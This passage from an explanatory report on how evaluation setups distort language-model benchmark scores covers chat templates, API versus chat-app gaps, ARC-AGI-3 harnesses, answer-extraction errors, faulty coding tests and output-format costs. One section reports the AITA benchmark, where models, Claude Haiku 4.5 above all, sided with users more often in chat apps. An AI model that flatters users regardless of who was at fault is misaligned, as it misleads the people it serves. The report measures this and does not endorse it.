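Two of the six drops in the smaller test, of half a point and two points, are too small to mean much, because they amount to one and four problems out of 200. The large drops mostly shrink or disappear when the example becomes an earlier turn in the chat. Llama 3.2 3B lost 18 points in the first comparison and 0.4 in the second, and Qwen3 32B went from a loss of 39 points to a gain of nearly 17. Moving the example should not have helped so much if the template itself prevented these models from solving the problems. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier-turn prompt also forbade explanation and the researchers graded the answers to it with different software.

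Counts of replies with no boxed answer also suggest that the length limit caused much of the drop in accuracy. In the larger test, Qwen3 8B scored 5.1% with a template and no solved example, and 91.2% of its replies had no box. When the researchers prefilled the start of its reply, every reply had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6%. Westerhoff and colleagues do not explain the drops in the 200-problem test or report how many replies there lacked a box, so this explanation is an inference. With the example as an earlier turn, Qwen3 8B and Qwen1.5 MoE still scored 3.7 and 6.1 points lower than on raw text, and missing boxes may not account for all of that gap.

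The same token limit can make the template look helpful. In a test on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the prompt contained no solved example. Given raw text, Qwen2.5 3B started to reason, ran out of tokens and scored 0.4%. With the template, it scored 40.1%. Under the same conditions, the template lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 70.6% to 47.9%.

A longer token limit matters more than either. On the hardest fifth of the mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B scored 5.6% on raw text with 50 tokens and 37.0% with 1,024. On the next hardest fifth, its score rose from 16.6% to 70.6%. The researchers did not repeat the template comparison with the longer limit, so their result doesn't show how the template affects a model that has enough tokens to finish its answer. An evaluator who compares the two formats should let the model finish and report how many replies had no readable answer, because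 accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

### The API and the chat app

Evaluators of commercial models usually send messages through the company's API (application programming interface, the route that other software uses), and the company's servers add the template. Most people instead type into an app such as ChatGPT, which also adds a hidden system prompt, tools such as web search, and rules for choosing which version of a model to use.

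Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks, running every question five times through each interface between March and May 2026. Because chatbot apps are slow to query, they cut six of the benchmarks to 858 especially informative questions and sampled from the other three.

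To rule out simpler explanations, they entered every question into a new chat in a fresh browser, with memory and personalisation switched off. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search the web because its app had no switch to turn search off. They sent each question through both routes within seconds. The same software then extracted and marked both sets of answers. People checked 1,280 of its results and agreed with 98.7% of them.

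| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage ends | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
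| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge in many fields | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Not siding with the user regardless | 79.1% | 67.2% |

The systems scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven averaged higher through the API, with gaps from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. A gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the average difference between two successive GPT versions, also measured through the API. But GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher in the app on HellaSwag and 2.5 points higher on BBQ.

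A good part of the average gap comes from AITA, which tests for flattery rather than knowledge or reasoning. It pairs posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong with rewritten versions that reverse who was at fault. A system loses credit when it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app, the largest gap in the audit. Without AITA, the average gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.3 points. However, the AITA gap matters most to someone who wants to know how often a product flatters its users, and a test through the API would have understated this.

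The app was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. The most extreme case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 94.0% to 75.0% and agreement between runs fell from 95.9% to 77.5%. The lower agreement could mean that the system had the ability but used it unreliably in the app, but occasional guessing would produce much the same result on a test with two options per question.

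The order of the systems also changed. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and by app score, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average is low partly because the systems scored close together on some benchmarks. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ranged only from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. A model that leads another by a large margin through the API is therefore likely to lead in the app too, but a lead of a point or two may not hold.

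The researchers then tried to reproduce the app's behaviour through the API. For five systems, they added system prompts that had circulated publicly, though these may have been incomplete or out of date. The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the app but barely changed the average accuracy gap between the two, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4, regardless of which scored higher. On two benchmarks and four models, they also varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how much the model could reason made a significant difference only for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, of about two points.

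The main limit of the audit is that the app and the API may serve different models. Companies don't generally disclose which version answers a message in the app, so Wang and colleagues matched each app model to the closest one listed for the API. If the app's version was weaker, part of the gap comes from the model rather than the interface. The researchers found no significant differences between accounts, but they could not see how the companies routed requests internally.

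For these systems, API scores overstated how well the apps answered the same questions. The audit does not show that the apps are less useful overall, because it switched off web search, which would probably help with factual questions, and used short test questions instead of real conversations.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

Harness design matters even more when a task takes many messages. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that is unrelated to ARC Challenge, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. A model plays through a long series of API requests, so its score depends on what the harness carries from one request to the next.

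ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model write notes and keep them during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it grows long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The results at different levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100, were:

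| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100% with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

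According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, and the model still has to discover the rules and choose every move. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore too strong a headline. The higher score did not come from spending more, since the adapter run cost about a third less at maximum effort and 60% less at medium effort.

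The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that the Standard harness limited the model's performance. With that harness, the score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort, but with the adapter it varied by no more than 1.5 points. A plausible explanation is that the model had to work things out again whenever its notes left out something it needed, and did this better when it could reason for longer. People who play the games remember their earlier thinking, so the adapter also makes the comparison with them fairer.

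However, the adapter does add memory. A model can do more when it keeps its reasoning between requests, so the 99.9% measures the model and its memory together. The Standard score also measures the model with memory, but the memory is more limited. By the definition of latent competence used earlier, the adapter reveals ability because it is a stated method of access that does not supply the answers. Running a much weaker model with equally good memory would show how much of the result depends on the model. If the weaker model still failed most of the games, memory alone could not explain Astra's score.

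The 99.9% score is the better guide to what a customer or an attacker could get from the model, if they have the same memory features. It is a poor basis for ranking OpenAI's model above a rival that ARC Prize tested only with the Standard harness, because a fair ranking requires the same harness for both models or an equally good adapter for each.

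## Errors in extracting and grading answers

Grading software can make mistakes in extracting an answer or comparing it with the answer key, even when a person could grade the reply correctly at a glance. Researchers can measure these errors by saving the replies and regrading them with different software.

### How software reads a reply

Harnesses read replies with pattern matchers, symbolic mathematics checkers or other language models, and often combine them.

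A pattern matcher searches a reply for text that fits patterns called regular expressions, or regexes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a list of regexes to extract answers from 80 models' replies to MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. One regex looks for the word "answer", an optional colon and a capital letter from A to J. It correctly extracts C from "Answer: (C)" but finds nothing in a reply that gives the text of option C without its letter. It also doesn't check that the letter stands alone, so it would extract D from "Answer: Definitely C".

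A symbolic checker turns the answer into a mathematical expression and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the key. It accepts 2√2 when the key has √8, but it first has to find the answer in the model's response. Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, looks by default for an answer in a box or for numbers and simple arithmetic. According to *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), it therefore gives no credit for a line such as "Answer: Evelyn", even when that is correct.

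A language model used as a grader usually receives the question, the answer key and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Some harnesses use a model only to extract the answer and leave the comparison to simpler software. Models handle varied wording better than simpler software does, but a weak model might reject "$2" because the key has "2.00".

A correct reply can lose the mark because the software finds no answer, takes the wrong string, or judges an equivalent answer unequal. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of all three from the company's public leaderboard:

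| Failure | What the model wrote | What the old software did |
|---|---|---|
| No answer found | "So it's 1/9" | Looked for a different sentence and found nothing |
| Wrong string taken | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0." | Kept only the 0 |
| Equivalent answer judged unequal | k = 1, where the key has 1 | Treated the two as different |

These failures need different fixes. Adding extraction patterns helps when the software finds no answer, but not when it finds a correct answer and fails to match it to the reference answer. Extra patterns can also make the software extract the wrong string more often.

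### Regrading mathematics answers

The leaderboard's mathematics test used 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the model had to end its reply as they did: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models did not and lost the mark. Hugging Face noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below the figures their developers had published.

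In February 2025, the company replaced the old software with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, which the old software couldn't read. Gains were largest in algebra, at 8.27 points, probably because its answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points on algebra or prealgebra.

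The average is a poor guide to any one model, since some model families lost most of their marks to the old software and others lost few. Hugging Face also did not report having people check the answers that Math-Verify newly accepted, so a small part of the gain could be undeserved.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separately measures how finding the answer and comparing it with the key affect scores. Its authors had noticed that two scorers differed by about 20 points on the same replies from Qwen3 models. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to put its final answer in a box, and often wrote only the box. The authors graded the replies with three scorers. The first read only the "Answer:" line and compared it with the key as text, after standardizing the notation. The second did the same but looked for a box if it found no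 such line. The third was Math-Verify.

| Model and test | "Answer:" line only | "Answer:" line or box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3 14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, extracting the boxed answer added 59.6 points, and checking for mathematical equality with Math-Verify added another 18.2. Text comparison had rejected answers such as 0.5 where the key had ½. Math-Verify added only about three points on AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, which is consistent with most of the 18-point gain on MATH-500 coming from different ways of writing the same value.

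Anyone who trusted the "Answer:" scorer would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these models. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by Sang, Xu and colleagues, describes MATH-500 scores 20 to more than 40 points below those in Qwen's own report. The gap led them to suspect the answer format.

The choice of scorer can reverse the apparent effect of training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports that after Qwen3 8B was trained to write shorter solutions, its score on MATH-500 rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the "Answer:" scorer but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify. The trained model wrote "Answer:" lines more often, and Math-Verify missed some of them. A version of Math-Verify that also read those lines recovered 129 of 4,000 replies, or 3.2 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

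Symbolic checking can also accept wrong answers. The authors count x² − 2x + 1 as a correct answer that text comparison rejected because the key had (x − 1)². The two expressions are equal, so a checker that tests only equality would accept either one, even if the question asked for factored form and only (x − 1)² was right.

### Which models lose the most marks

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. Each model was told to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The paper compared grades from pattern matching with grades from Nemotron Super, a large Nvidia model. People who graded a sample of the replies agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time.

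Larger models generally broke the format less often, but on mathematics questions with written answers, more than 60% of the replies from Llama 3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen3 32B were unreadable to the software. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, medium and large models often had failure rates close to zero.

A readable answer could still lose credit at the comparison step. The table shows how many points pattern-based grading added to or subtracted from each score, and at which step.

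| Model and task | Total change | From unreadable replies | From the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The largest Llama model lost far more on mathematics than the 8-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3 27B followed the format on reading-comprehension questions, but its answers were too wordy for software that measured how closely their wording matched the answer key. Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models on multiple-choice questions. The software handled Qwen's usual phrasing poorly but handled Gemma's well.

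Unreadable replies are often wrong anyway. More than 60% of Llama 3 70B's replies on mathematics were unreadable, but they lowered its score by only 29 points, so fewer than half of them were correct.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit that ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, has several scoring rules and doesn't name an official one. Exact match requires the reply to be identical to the expected answer, while prefix match only requires the reply to begin with it. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.3% by exact match and 80.0% by prefix match on the same replies. But the median difference was only 1.3 points among the eight models whose scores changed with the extraction rule.

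Answer extraction can also fail more often in one language than in another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, and uses prompts in English and Korean that instruct models to put their final answer in a box. The software failed to extract an answer from 13.33% of Gemma 3 4B's English replies and 97.99% of its Korean ones. When the researchers improved the software's patterns for Korean, the Korean failure rate fell to 1.14%, so nearly all of those replies had contained a usable answer. Olmo 3 7B's failure rate in Korean fell from 66.77% to 14.81%.

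The researchers then read 160 of the replies that the improved software still could not handle. Only two contained a valid answer, and the rest gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered. Improving the software barely changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99), because the problem had been severe for only a few of them.

Extraction failures are usually rare for strong recent models. In their comparison of APIs and chat apps, Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract answers, with pattern matching as a backup. This found a usable answer in 101,977 of 102,048 replies (99.9%) from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pattern matching alone does somewhat worse. In one set of tests for *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), it failed on 4.0% of replies from Qwen3.5 4B, 4.7% from Gemini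 3.1 Flash-Lite and 6.0% from Gemma 4 31B.

A faulty harness can still give a strong model a very low score. SecEval, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, limits replies to five tokens, but the service Berriche and colleagues used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness searched the error messages for option letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

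### How well extractors agree with people

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately software extracts answers from models' replies. They had four people read 1,000 replies from eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to questions from a corrected version of MMLU. For each reply, the readers recorded which option the model chose, or that it gave no valid answer.

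The researchers compared these readings with those from a pattern matcher, from first-token probabilities and from xFinder, a model trained to extract answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In the table, a kappa of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Method | No format set | Reasoning requested | Answer format set | Solved examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
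| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt set an answer format, patterns did almost as well as people. When it asked for reasoning, both kinds of software became less reliable, while people still agreed with one another. Patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, and the models' average accuracy was 57.6% when patterns extracted the answers and 60.3% when xFinder did. Setting a format makes replies easier to read, but it can make the answers worse.

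xFinder mostly disagreed with people when it reported an answer from a reply that people thought had no valid one. One reply said that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but ended "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues count replies that contradict themselves like this as invalid. They made 1,000 of them by changing the final answer to contradict the reasoning, and the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9%. This standard is strict, because a marker could reasonably accept the stated letter. But xFinder also flagged only 10.9% of 1,000 replies that argued for several answers.

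More seriously, an extractor can answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that did not settle on any option. For one type of such reply to school science questions, the larger xFinder model still reported an answer letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. The model under test would have received credit for answers the extractor supplied.

Models vary widely in how accurately they grade answers. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen3 14B agreed with the reference marks on 98.6% of MMLU replies and 93.6% of replies to MATH problems. Pattern matching agreed on 88.1% and 73.3%, and Qwen3 0.6B on only 50.2% and 58.7%. Their own grader, a classifier with 210 million parameters trained only for grading, reached 98.5% and 93.7%. They trained it on marks from Nemotron, which also supplied the reference marks, so the comparison would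 not reveal errors that the classifier shares with Nemotron.

### When lenient extraction gives too much credit

A harness with looser rules for extracting answers will recover some correct ones, but it may also extract answers that the model never gave. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report making this mistake in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. Their benchmark tests knowledge about Taiwan with four-option questions, and the prompt instructs models to put the chosen letter in a box. Under the stated rule, a reply without a readable box is wrong.

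Until 14 October 2026, however, their public leaderboard used a backup rule for replies without a box. It accepted a letter at the start of the reply or, failing that, any option letter in the text. The researchers meant the rule to be charitable, but it graded models more leniently the more often they did not follow the instruction to box their answers. A model that wrote a box in 6% of its replies to exam questions ranked two places above one that did so in 95%. When Huang and colleagues removed the backup rule, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The median change was a drop of 2.4 points.

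The models had earned some of the marks they lost. One Taiwanese model, Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, boxed its answer in only 32.2% of its exam replies. It scored 16.5% under the strict rule and 47.9% when software searched the whole reply. Picking a random letter for every unboxed reply would have added only about 17 points, and the score rose by 31, so the model evidently knew many of the answers. But it's impossible to tell from a lenient score alone how much of such a gain comes from knowledge and how much from stray letters.

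The software released with ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, looks for the words "The answer is X." in a model's reply and picks an option at random if it doesn't find them. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of tests that use images, found that a Llama model usually wrote "The answer is (X)." instead, so the software replaced those answers with random guesses. Accepting both formats, and giving no credit for replies that were still unreadable, raised the score from 44.8% to 74.3%. Guessing on the remaining replies would have raised it to about 80%, so random guessing could also inflate the score by several points.

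Another test in the audit, MMAD, has a backup rule that turns unclear replies into one of the answer options. People checked a sample of 65 such replies from Pixtral 12B and found that the rule gave too much credit in 40 cases and too little in none. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* found that changing only these backup rules did not reliably change which model came first.

Leaving unreadable replies out of the calculation can inflate a score even more. One task in CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable ones. Gemma 4 31B gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of its ability. Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9% when they used a consistent prompt and a model to grade the answers.

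Dropping replies is common, though few cases are so extreme. Tao and colleagues, who also asked each model how confident it was, dropped an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence level. For Qwen3 0.6B, they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000 replies. If a model follows the format more often on questions that are easy for it, the accuracy measured on the remaining replies will be too high.

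### Whether format failures should cost marks

Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer in the wrong format should be marked wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts replies that the software can't read as wrong, because following instructions in the language of the test is part of a model's ability. Gemma 3 4B put its answers in a box far more often in English than in Korean. This is a weakness for anyone who builds Korean software on it, because a program that expects a box will fail without one even if the answer is correct.

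A strict rule is also simple, and it won't mistake a stray letter for an answer. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide a limited budget among several problems, gives no credit when its software can't read a reply or when the grader fails or runs out of time. This keeps the calculation simple, but a model can lose credit because of a fault in the software.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge, reasoning or reading. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test formatting, so they ignored superficial differences in format when they regraded the replies.

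Penalizing a model for using the wrong format is hard to justify when the prompt misled it. An early version of the OpenTWBench prompt illustrated the required format with 甲, a Chinese character used to number list items, instead of a letter. Mistral Large copied the example and answered with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 instead of A, B, C and D. In one subject, 827 of its 828 unreadable replies were real answers in this form. After Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompt, the model's benchmark score rose from 58.2% to 83.9%, moving it from last place to first. With the original prompt, only 17 of a Qwen model's 60,389 replies had been unreadable. A penalty is even harder to justify for the "Answer: Evelyn" replies that Math-Verify missed, because the model had used exactly the format that the prompt requested.

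The dispute is partly about what a single score should measure, and a benchmark can avoid that question by publishing two scores. Huang and colleagues now report both the strict and the lenient score, along with the share of replies that used the format. Readers who need output for another program can use the strict score, while those interested in a model's knowledge can use the lenient one, as long as people have checked a sample of the answers marked correct under it.

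### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks have the same problem in another form. The harness runs the model's code through automated tests instead of comparing a reply with a key, and the model gets credit only if the code passes. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known benchmark of this kind. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 tasks based on reported issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code to resolve the issue.

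OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable, human-checked subset of SWE-bench. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were limiting scores, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

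That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the tasks that models found hardest. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have faulty tests. The best model was failing about 19% of the tasks, so faulty tests could explain a large part of its failures.

The benchmark could also overstate models' abilities, since OpenAI found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. This may help especially with faulty tests. A model that remembers the original solution can reproduce details that the test requires but that are missing from the task description, while a new and equally good solution would fail. SWE-bench Verified can therefore understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others, and the total score doesn't show which error is larger.

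A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, an automated check flagged 27.4% of its tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Some tests require details that the task description leaves out, so they reject correct work. Others check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

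## When a required output format lowers accuracy

A required output format can make a model's answer worse, so even a perfect grader would give it a lower score. Software that calls a language model often requires replies in JSON, a format that stores information in named fields. For the MMLU question about the list from 25 to 100, a JSON reply might have a "reasoning" field for the working and an "answer" field containing 76.

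If a model gets 80% of questions right in free form and 74% right in JSON, the format tax is 6 points. A negative tax means the format raised accuracy. For a fair comparison, both runs need the same token limit, and the scorer must extract answers equally reliably from both formats.

### The request and the decoder

The tax has two possible sources. One is the request itself, because an instruction to use JSON changes the text the model is continuing. The model may then write less working, or give its answer before the working. The other is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. At each step it sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

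p_constrained(token) = p(token) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of beginning its reply with "To" and a 0.02 probability of beginning with an opening brace. If the format permits only the brace, Z is 0.02 and the brace's probability rises to 1. The model must then continue from an opening it would rarely have produced. The software also checks only one token at a time, so it can lead the model to a point where every permitted continuation is poor.

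Under some conditions, constrained decoding cannot do harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, assume that the prompt and the working stay the same, that the format permits the correct answer, and that an answer in any other format earns nothing. The probability of the correct answer Y*, which has T tokens, then becomes

P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)

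Each Z is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. The software blocks only replies that would have scored zero. The proof does not apply if the software also constrains the working, or if the grader gives credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked models for the last letters of several names. They let the models reason freely and constrained only a second step that wrote out the answer. With the same reasoning, the constraint raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for answers from Qwen3 1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for answers from Qwen3.5 9B. It ruled out some invalid answers as well as bad formatting, which probably helped.

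### Early evidence

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting structured output: a JSON mode that enforces valid JSON, a prompt that asks for a format, and a free-text reply that the model then converts. The study tested five models with nine prompt wordings. On reasoning tasks, models usually scored lower under stricter methods, while converting a free-text reply gave almost the same accuracy as free text. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when it also specified the fields.

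Part of the loss came from answering before reasoning. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. For example, it made Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly more accurate at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses.

The free and structured prompts may also not have been comparable. Will Kurt argued this in a reply cited in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). He ran new tests on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results.

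### Ten models and four formats

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open and four commercial models with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tests were MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The formats had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and each reply could run to 8,192 tokens.

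Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if the reply broke the required format. They used a language model to grade MATH-500 because their first scorer had missed correct answers in structured replies, which made the average drop in accuracy look like 10.1 points instead of 6.6.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with format requested | Change with format requested and enforced |
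|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

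Running the six open models on three tests in four formats, with and without constrained decoding, gives 144 comparisons. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in four. Chance would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so it could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Losses were most common on MATH-500, occurring in 40 of 48 comparisons. Only seven of the 48 GPQA comparisons were significant in either direction, partly because that test has fewer questions.

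The commercial model GPT-5 nano lost accuracy like the open models, but the three newer commercial models showed almost no loss when the prompt merely requested a format. Three models are too few to represent all recent commercial models, and nobody outside the companies knows whether training on structured output explains the difference.

A required format can also raise accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano scored 13.5 points higher on ZebraLogic when the prompt requested JSON than in free form. Lee and colleagues read 100 replies from this model and 100 from Grok 4.1 Fast to problems that each model got right only in the structured format, and found that most of the free-form replies contained genuine reasoning errors. The separate reasoning field may have led the models to work through the clues more carefully.

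A required format can also make writing worse. Asking for LaTeX, which mixes typesetting commands with the text, lowered five models' writing quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Another language model assigned the scores. Removing the commands before scoring barely changed the results, so the writing itself had become worse.

### Which source costs more

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues ran the open models on the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included a fuller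 description of the format or solved examples.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three models on 200 GSM8K questions. Asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet Yuan and colleagues found a similar drop for Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, from 84.1% to 60.3%, when they only requested a format, even after they excluded replies that broke it. How much of the loss comes from the request and how much from enforcement probably depends on the exact prompt and software as well as the model.

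Enforcement can also sharply lower accuracy for a particular model and format. On MATH-500, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points when the software enforced XML but none when it enforced JSON. Many of its XML replies contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. With the same prompt and constraint, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 nano to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

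Chat training may also change the effect of a constraint. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently made instruction-trained models worse at text-generation tasks. This may be because a base model needs help to keep to any format, while a chat model has already learned its own way of laying out an answer.

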